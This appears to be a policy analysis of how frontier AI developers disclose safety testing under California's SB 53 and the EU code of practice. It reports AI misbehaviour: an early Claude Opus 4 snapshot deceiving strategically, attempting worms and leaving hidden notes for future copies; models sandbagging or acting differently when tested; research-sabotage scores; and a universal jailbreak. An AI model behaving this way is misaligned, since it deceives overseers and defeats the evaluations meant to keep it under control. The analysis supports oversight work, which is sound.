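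That conclusion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation of the hacking scores, which attributed the gap between o1 and o1-preview largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. By that account, the tested version of o1 lost points largely because of a weakness that OpenAI reduced before the release. The released o1 may still have deserved its "low" rating for hacking, but the card includes no repeat test to confirm this.

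In its explanation of 19 December, OpenAI wrote that it had run the tests of o1's written reasoning on the released version. But the largest of them, a search for signs of deception in about 100,000 answers, used answers from o1-preview, and OpenAI reported the result as a share of "o1's responses". OpenAI had also launched an improved o1 on 17 December, two days before it told users which checkpoints it had tested, and the card does not cover that version.

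thezvi had tried to work out the versions for himself. He concluded that the tests of harmful content had not used the released o1, and assumed that METR's tests had. If OpenAI's later account is right, he was wrong both times. The card does mention that METR tested "an earlier checkpoint", but only in passing, and OpenAI used the name "o1" for almost everything else.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

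Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes tried to write computer worms and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the model "either internally or externally".

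Anthropic published this advice in the system card and clearly stated that it concerned an early snapshot. The company blamed most of the behaviour on a serious flaw it had not yet fixed. Early versions of Opus 4 obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt far too readily, and most of Apollo's tests used a prompt that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic then trained the model further, partly on a dataset it had accidentally left out earlier, and believed that this had largely solved the problem.

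Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on its own tests of similar scenarios and concluded that the final Opus 4 behaved roughly like other models already in use.

So readers of this card know which version Apollo tested, unlike readers of the first o1 card, but they have to take Anthropic's word for the improvement. Testing an early snapshot was still sensible, because Apollo warned Anthropic while it could still act. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor called it a "strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final model, but thought it far worse that other companies admitted no such risks.

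*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the problem that a glaring flaw in an early snapshot can hide subtler ones, because testers may blame the glaring one for behaviour that has another cause. Removing that flaw would then leave the other cause in the released model, and nobody would have looked for it. Anthropic thought the flaw explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely", which leaves room for another cause.

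### GPT-5.5 and its outside testers

By 2026 OpenAI was more open about which versions outside groups tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before the release. OpenAI wrote in the system card that these "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received "a representative launch checkpoint" and another with fewer refusals for its biology tests.

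This is much better than the first o1 card, but readers still have to trust OpenAI about the words "slightly" and "representative" because the card doesn't describe how the checkpoints differed from the released model. The o1 case suggests that a difference a company considers small can affect test results.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that got forbidden hacking advice from GPT-5.5 for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Safeguards can run outside the model, so the institute could have had the right weights and still been unable to test what users would get.

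These mismatches arise partly because careful testing takes time. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Outside testers who get a full month before the release have to start with an earlier checkpoint, unless the company stops improving the model while they work. Companies racing to release a model are unlikely to do that, so the practical solution is usually to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

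### Versions in the EU code

The EU code is unusual in defining "model" with this problem in mind. In its glossary, Samwald and colleagues recognise that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In the code's provisions on risk assessment, "the model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely.

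A signatory that tested only a weak early checkpoint would therefore not have assessed "the model" in the code's sense. But the definition leaves some room for argument, because its list of versions uses "and/or" and the meaning of "model" in each passage depends on what "the context requires".

Several of the code's provisions then deal with versions more directly:

- Measure 7.1(3) requires the Model Report to describe the versions that the company sells or uses, or is about to, and how their risks and safeguards differ.
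- Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires an explanation of how the test scores compare "across the model versions, and across the evaluation settings".
- Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the tools and supporting software that the company expects people to use with the model. They must also match the skill of the criminals or other attackers who might misuse it.
- Appendix 3.4 requires the company to give its testers adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside testers.

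Measure 7.1(3) covers only versions on the market or in use, so a checkpoint that the company made, tested and then replaced need not appear in that description. Measure 7.3(1)(e) should fill this gap. It does not explicitly require the company to name the checkpoint behind each score, but a company could hardly compare scores across versions without saying which version each score came from.

A signatory does not have to repeat every test on the final version. Measure 1.2 lets it reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", which is essentially what OpenAI did for o1. But Measure 4.1 requires the company to leave a safety margin that accounts for possible improvements in the model after the tests. The company must also explain that margin to the AI Office, so an official could challenge the decision.

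None of this requires a company to name the tested version publicly. Even when a company must publish a summary of its Model Report, the code does not require the summary to mention versions.

Measure 3.5 may indirectly help the public learn how the released version performs, even if the company never reveals which version it tested itself. After the release, a signatory must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators may publish their findings but do not have to, and the company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The duty to give access does not apply where a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

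### What SB 53 leaves unsaid

SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, in its transparency report, its assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model". The law does not specify whether the developer must have assessed the exact version that it deploys.

Other parts of the statute leave it unclear whether a modified model counts as a new model. A developer must publish a new report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that a model remains the same model as it changes. If so, an assessment of an early checkpoint is an assessment of the model. But the definition of a frontier model also mentions fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that further training can produce a new model. In that case, the developer should assess the new model or at least explain why the old results still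 apply.

The report must include the model's release date, but it doesn't have to mention the dates of the tests, the system prompt, the tools, the computing power used for each answer or whether the testers had a version without safeguards.

A safety framework could make up for some of this. In METR's example framework, an imaginary developer runs lighter tests after each phase of post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. In California, a large developer that promised this would have to run those tests, but would not have to publish which checkpoint each result came from.

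Defenders of the law could reply that a company that hid a mismatch would break the ban on misleading statements. That is probably true in a flagrant case, such as a company knowingly presenting a weak checkpoint's scores as those of a much stronger released model. Most cases would be less clear. OpenAI, for example, warned in the first o1 card that its figures might vary slightly, and it had considered whether the earlier results still applied. A company in that position could argue that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

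The ban also does little to reveal a mismatch. People found out about o1 because the scores looked oddly low and an employee discussed them online. If the near-final checkpoint had scored slightly above o1-preview, probably nobody would have asked.

### Checkpoint A and checkpoint B

A hypothetical large developer that has also signed the EU code illustrates what each set of rules would reveal. Its danger threshold for hacking is 40% on a set of 200 challenges. Checkpoint A solves 62 of them, or 31%, and an outside firm that tests the same checkpoint gets a similar result.

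The company then trains the model for three more weeks to make it better at following instructions and using tools, which produces checkpoint B. Just before the company releases B, the staff have time to repeat only 50 of the challenges, which they pick at random. B solves 19, or 38%. The margin of error for such a small sample is about 12 percentage points either way, so B might well score above 40% on the full set.

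| What happened | California: what the public report must include | EU: what the AI Office must receive |
|---|---|---|
| A scored 31% | A summary of the result, with no figure required | The score and the method |
| B scored 38% on a partial repeat | A summary, if the repeat was an assessment under the company's framework | The score and the method |
| The company trained the model further after testing A | Nothing specific | A comparison of the scores across versions |
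| The outside firm tested only A | The extent of the firm's involvement | The firm's access, and its report if available |
| The company relied on A's results for B | Nothing specific | A justification, including the safety margin |

In California the company could write that it had assessed the model's hacking ability, with help from an outside firm, and had not found that the model reached the threshold. Readers would assume that all this testing was done on the model they were reading about. If the company added the 31% without mentioning B's result, the statement would mislead readers more, even though it would look more informative. The company would also take a greater legal risk, because it knew about the 38%.

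The AI Office would have both scores, so an official would see that three weeks of training had brought the model close to the threshold. The company would have to explain why its safety margin was large enough. Measure 1.2 also requires signatories to take the results of lighter tests into account and expand their assessment accordingly, so the official could ask why the staff had not run the other 150 challenges before the launch.

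If the company published a European summary, it could describe the hacking risk as acceptable without mentioning A or B. The public would learn about the mismatch only if the company disclosed it or an outsider tested B and published a different result.

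## Whether a claim about a danger threshold can be checked

Even if a company publishes its report on time and tests the exact version it releases, readers may be unable to tell whether the model is below a danger threshold. Readers of Google's report could not tell in June 2025, because Google had not published the number behind its alert threshold for automating AI research.

Outsiders can check a claim that a model is below a threshold only if four conditions hold:

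- The company has stated the threshold in measurable terms.
- It has shown the test results.
- Its tests drew out the model's full ability.
- Someone other than the developer can inspect or repeat the tests.

Claims that a model has reached a threshold need less scrutiny than claims that it hasn't, because they commit the company to stronger safeguards. A company that wrongly places a model below a threshold avoids the expense of those safeguards, and other people bear the risk.

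### Measurable thresholds

In 2025 Anthropic's threshold for weapons was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background. Nobody can measure "significantly help" directly, so a company has to explain which test results would count as evidence of it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under one of its 28 criteria, a company should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the paper's invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, because real laboratory work is harder than the test. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so more testing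 is needed.

Companies can object that a single number cannot measure how dangerous a model is. A fixed threshold might lead staff to ignore other evidence, and nobody may know where to set one for a new kind of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's framework in which the company took this view. Anthropic listed some abilities that might need stronger safeguards, but declined to set thresholds for them until it had studied them further.

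That is a fair position for a while, but a company that takes it cannot claim that a model is below the threshold. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all their evidence together. They suggest that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, and revise the set as it learns more. A company that has published no such set can explain away any score after seeing it.

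### Results that a reader can interpret

A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had faced a harder format on one test. Google may still have been right that the model was below its danger threshold, since answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. But readers who saw the experts' scores would have wanted to hear that argument.

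Small details of the method can also change what a result appears to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement.

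The usual objection to publishing test results is that they could help attackers. Under STREAM, a company may leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, that publicly confirms what it has seen. The company can also publish a sample question with the name of the virus blacked out. Readers then get less direct evidence, but they don't depend entirely on the company's word.

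### Tests that draw out the model's full ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks a tool, stops too early or puts its answer in the wrong format. Users can often fix such problems, so testers need to fix them first. This work is called elicitation, and poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 review on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes cases in which outside researchers got higher scores from a model than its developer did. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. On a group of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, while it had scored 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable.

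The review also helps explain the mismatched figures in Google's May 2025 card. Google first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one attempt at each AI research task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, and the result was above 0.7. Allowing several attempts is often fairer, because real users can try again and keep the best answer.

A model may also deliberately underperform on tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

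No tester can prove that nobody will ever find a better prompt, but a company can meet this condition without such proof. Its testers can try at least as hard as the attackers it is worried about, and it can leave a gap below the threshold for whatever they missed. It can also describe what they tried, so that an expert reader can judge whether the effort was serious.

### Inspection by someone else

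Even a detailed card is the developer's own account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more cannot solve this by itself, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine non-public evidence and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

Outside evaluators add little if they have limited access to the model and a reason to please its developer. The developer usually chooses them, may pay them, and decides what they can see. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model.

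Brundage and colleagues would deal with this by making auditors disclose their financial ties and by stopping companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out that the company had seriously deceived them. So an outside check is worth having now, but it still depends a good deal on the company's honesty.

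Some evidence may be too dangerous to show even to a confidential reviewer. For papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let researchers mention such evidence but not use it to support a claim that a model is below a threshold. The same rule would suit system cards, because a company could keep the evidence secret if it limited its claims to what its other evidence supports.

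### What studies of the cards found

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each chemical or biological benchmark, they judged whether the report met each relevant criterion fully, partly or not at all. They then invited the companies to dispute the results.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included giving full details of elicitation, a sample question, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

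These grades should be read with some caution. Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and the companies could not have been following it because it came out after the three reports. The study also leaves out red-teaming and trials with human volunteers, which may be part of a company's case. And a report can score well on STREAM even if the tests were poor, because the standard covers only the reporting.

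AI Lab Watch's review was harsher. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold. o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, but OpenAI did not explain why the model was still below the threshold. OpenAI also argued that its models solved too few professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but Deep Research had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be enough.

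The review is less critical of Google's hacking claim because the scores were low enough to suggest that the model was safe, though Google did not say what would have changed its conclusion. This is one blogger's reading, and he calls his own examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked". But his main complaint, that the companies did not explain how their scores led to their conclusions, matches what Reed and colleagues found with a more systematic method.

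Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, looked at a wider group of 13 companies. They scored each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, with two researchers judging every indicator separately and agreeing 89% of the time. Several of the indicators correspond roughly to the conditions for checking a claim:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
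|---|---|
| Its risk thresholds | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests run before release, published at release | 4 |
| A risk test that outsiders could repeat | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its tests | 0 |

IBM, which spent only about $10 million on its model, was the one company with a repeatable risk test. To count as repeatable, a test needed public code and prompts. That is a strict standard for a test about biological weapons, so it is partly to be expected that only one company met it.

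The problem extends beyond the largest developers. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims in 68 model cards from Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Only 26% of the safety claims were well supported and 28% had no substantiation, which was worse than for the claims as a whole. These percentages can't be applied to frontier system cards, because most of the documents studied are very different.

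### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 does not guarantee any of the four conditions. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company could comply by naming a score on a particular test, or by writing that a staff committee will decide whether a model gives "meaningful" help to weapon-makers.

The developer summarises its own results, and SB 53 does not mention elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. A company that ran each test once, without tools, does not have to disclose that in its summary, and one that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

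The Legislature could have let each company set its own threshold and still required it to publish a number. There is a reasonable case for letting companies choose, because they know their models and legislators would struggle to pick a sensible number.

The law may become stricter in practice without an amendment. A framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers adopted something like STREAM, a company that ignored it would find it harder to explain how it incorporates best practices. A company must also keep any promise it makes in its framework to use a precise threshold or an outside test.

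### False and misleading statements

The ban on materially false or misleading statements is the closest thing in SB 53 to a check on claims about a danger threshold. It should also cover blog posts and interviews, since it is not limited to the transparency report.

To use the law's exception, a developer must have acted both in good faith and reasonably. Suppose that three companies set their danger threshold at 50% on a hacking test, and each wrongly announces that its model is below it:

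- Company A tested carefully and got 35%. Months later an outsider invents a technique that raises the score to 60%. The statement was honest and reasonable, so the exception applies.
- Company B also got 35% and believed it, but had not given the model the tools that its own customers use. The company acted in good faith, but a court could well find the statement unreasonable.
- Company C published a score of 35% and left out a score of 55% from a second team. It would have great difficulty showing good faith, even if its published method was standard.

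The example depends on all three companies having a numerical threshold. If they had said only that their models gave hackers no "meaningful" help, even Company C could have argued that 55% was not meaningful. The ban is therefore stronger against companies that state measurable thresholds than against those that avoid them.

Someone also has to discover the false statement, and Company C's public summary doesn't have to include the figures that would reveal it. SB 53 protects some employees who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, but it doesn't protect outside testers, who may be the most likely to notice bad elicitation.

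The ban on misleading statements about a model's dangers is also limited to catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. A company that misled the public about its model's ability to manipulate voters would probably not break it.

### Risk tiers and safety margins in the EU code

The EU code comes much closer to meeting the conditions, although most of the evidence goes only to the AI Office. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory's risk tiers to be measurable and to describe what a model can do. There must always be at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a company cannot run out of thresholds as its models improve. Tiers are compulsory for weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. For any other risk, a company can use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

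The code does not define "measurable" or specify the numbers. A company could therefore set a tier so high that no model would reach it for years. But it would have to justify that tier in its framework and explain how using it keeps the risk acceptable. The AI Office can challenge the explanation, while no California agency has express power to do the same.

The code's safety margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation, safeguards that attackers might get around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Suppose a tier begins at 50%, and the company's last three models each gained about 10 percentage points when outsiders tested them with better tools. A new model that scores 43% is below the tier, but another 10 points would take it over, so the company should not treat it as safely below the line. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate",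 so the company proposes its size.

Measure 7.2 also requires the company to list the conditions that would undermine its justification for proceeding. This is close to what Reed and colleagues looked for in the three reports and could not find, but a company could list only future events, such as a new tool for the model, without saying which test score would have changed its decision.

### Five samples from each test

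Measure 7.3 requires the company to provide at least five random samples of the inputs and the model's outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office does not have to rely on scores alone. The company must also include any run that materially shaped its understanding of a risk.

Five random samples will usually reveal a large fault. If a broken tool spoiled 40% of the answers, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Smaller faults are easier to miss. If 26 of 200 answers were refusals that the testers had marked as wrong, the chance is only about 50%. For a fault that affects 2% of the answers, it is about 10%.

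The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must then supply a "sufficiently large number". With 30 samples, the chance of seeing at least one of those refusals rises to about 98%. Officials would do well to ask for more routinely, because they would otherwise have no particular reason to ask after seeing five samples that look normal.

### Elicitation and repeatable tests

Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must minimise the risk of underestimating what the model can do and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The appendix suggests fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts and giving it more computing power for each answer.

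Elicitation must match the skill of likely attackers, which gives testers a sensible point at which to stop. But the company writes the risk scenarios that describe those attackers, and a company that imagines only amateur hackers gives its testers an easier job than one that imagines a professional gang. An official checking whether the elicitation was good enough should probably read the scenarios first.

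Appendix 3.1 of the EU code of practice also requires the tests to be reproducible, meaning that other people using the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results. A company can show this by having outsiders repeat the tests, or by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and elicitation methods. Wan and colleagues insist on public code and prompts, which the code of practice does not require.

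### Outside evaluators and the two 20-day periods

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators as well as internal ones. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience of testing models and proper information security. The company may not store or analyse their questions to the model, or the model's answers, without their permission.

The figure of 20 business days appears twice in these provisions, as the suggested time for running most evaluations (Appendix 3.4) and as the time a company might keep a public call for evaluators open (Appendix 3.5). Both are examples, not fixed minimums. A company that gave its testers a week would not automatically break the code, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that a week was enough.

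The public call for evaluators matters because a company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one. It must explain this in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it could tempt a company to advertise on terms no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office should therefore look at the advertisement as well as the result of the search.

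The code requires an independent evaluator to have no financial dependence on the signatory, but it does not say whether a fee creates such dependence. A firm with many clients would probably qualify, while one that earned most of its income from a single developer probably would not. METR avoids the question by taking no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its past evaluations, up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and were done without the companies' involvement.

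### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The most important exemption in the code is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company does not need outside evaluators before releasing such a model, and several of its duties on later access, updates and publication may not apply. It must still assess the risks itself and send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model qualifies.

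Appendix 2 sets out the comparison, which the company makes separately for each risk. The company first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that has completed the code's full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received, or one that was on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

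The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. There must also be no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

Some exemption of this kind makes sense, because a company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested thoroughly should not have to use up a month of scarce evaluators' time. The code also requires more evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, when it called the model "not a frontier model" and published no system card. Under the code, OpenAI would have had to name a reference model, compare the two models' scores and explain the comparison to the AI Office.

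One weakness of the comparison is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if the AI Office has never seen a report on it. Google could use Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, as long as it had no reasonable grounds to consider that model's risks unacceptable.

Small increases can also add up. A model that qualifies for the exemption can become the reference for the next one, once its developer has assessed its risks and the AI Office has received the report. If each of five successive models scored two points higher than the one before, the last would be ten points above the original reference. No outside evaluator would have had to test any of the five. The AI Office could object that the total increase was no longer minor, but only if it looked further back than the latest comparison.

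Benchmarks can also be too easy to show a difference between models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. If the reference model scores 98%, a much more capable successor can score at most two points higher. The code requires "state-of-the-art" benchmarks, which ought to exclude such a test, but the company chooses the benchmarks before the AI Office learns of them from the Model Report.

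### Threshold claims in 2026

There is less evidence from after SB 53 took effect, and it does not suggest much improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top grade, a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four failed.

Mistral, one of those four, has signed the whole EU code, yet Meta, which refused to sign, received a higher grade. So a signature is a poor guide to how well a company assesses risk, at least as this institute judges it. The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect in July. Because the grade combines six indicators, it does not show which conditions for checking a claim each company failed to meet.

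Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as an example of the most cooperative disclosure currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and another outside group published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report and relied substantially on its own methods to measure the model's abilities, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims.

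## The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published the system card the same day and rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not applying the safeguards that its own framework required for a model with that rating.

Such a lapse could be illegal under SB 53. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case might become the law's first test.

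### The "High" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On one benchmark, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model's hacking ability was High, but it could not rule this out and treated the model as High to be safe.

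OpenAI also held back full API access to the model and set up a vetting programme for security professionals, though paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*.

These measures were meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project was concerned with misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research.

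### The disputed words

OpenAI's framework has a table that lists the risks and safeguards for each threshold. One entry for a High rating in cybersecurity requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The entry does not mention autonomy, and it applies even if OpenAI never releases the model to the public.

OpenAI mentioned autonomy in the neighbouring column, on risks, where it warned that a model able to get past its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". It defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

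In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording of this passage was "ambiguous" and could be read to mean that a High rating alone required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models with High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

### Which reading is better

The Midas Project read the safeguard entry literally and argued that OpenAI owed the misalignment safeguards because it had rated the model High. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The entry does set other conditions, requiring misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added autonomy as a further condition but did not.

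The table's layout gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk in the same row. The only risk in that row that clearly calls for misalignment safeguards is the one involving long-range autonomy. The reading also makes practical sense, because a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape its developer's control.

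A second table, on capabilities OpenAI was still studying, leaves the matter unresolved. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this would go further than the Midas Project's claim, since a High rating in biology alone would trigger the report. But OpenAI listed the report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so the requirement may apply only to models with that capability.

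The framework's list of arguments that OpenAI might use in a safeguards report is more helpful. For misaligned models, the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that a High rating calls for a report even if OpenAI thinks the model is not autonomous enough to cause severe harm, and that OpenAI has to demonstrate this in the report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, would judge whether the evidence was good enough.

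The Midas Project therefore probably had the better reading. But the two readings may differ less in practice than they appeared to, because OpenAI could have met the stricter one without building new safeguards if it had strong evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

### The evidence about autonomy

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based this on "proxy evaluations", which are tests of related skills, and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. In the system card OpenAI named one such test, TerminalBench, but did not give the model's score or say what score would have indicated long-range autonomy.

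OpenAI also admitted in the card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy. It had made this capability a research category when it revised the framework in April 2025, partly because it considered its understanding of the threat too immature for closer tracking. So on OpenAI's reading, a safeguard that may have been legally binding depended on a threshold the company had not yet defined.

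The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the necessary autonomy. It pointed out that the company's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Some results in the card support the critics. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work.

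Other results support OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, gave the model tests that required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages, and it solved none. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. This seems like better evidence of limited autonomy than an unreported TerminalBench score, but OpenAI did not mention it when it discussed the subject.

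Apollo Research tested whether the model could sabotage AI research when told to. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was largely of this kind. But the tasks were short and ran in a sandbox, so the results show little about whether the model could work alone for days.

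OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently. It could not be sure whether the model was High for hacking, so it assumed that the model was. It had no reliable test for long-range autonomy either, but it assumed that the model lacked this ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards under either reading of the framework.

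### What OpenAI had in place

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months before the release. By February the monitoring system covered all internal use of Codex with standard supporting software. It checked the model's activity afterwards, so it could reveal misbehaviour but not stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

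OpenAI considered the monitoring useful evidence because it suggested that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment. The framework allows a company to argue that a model is well aligned, as well as that it lacks autonomy. But OpenAI's defence was that the High standard for misalignment safeguards did not apply, and it did not claim in the card to have met that standard.

### The legal argument

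Critics had accused companies of breaking their own frameworks before. In the week Newsom signed SB 53, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI had released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of the safety policy it had published in August 2025. SB 53 was not yet in force, so it did not require xAI to follow the policy.

By February 2026 OpenAI did have such a duty, and the case against it has four steps:

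1. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its published safety framework.
2. OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating and used it internally without safeguards of the required standard.
4. If so, OpenAI's assurances that it had complied may also have been misleading, which would be a separate violation.

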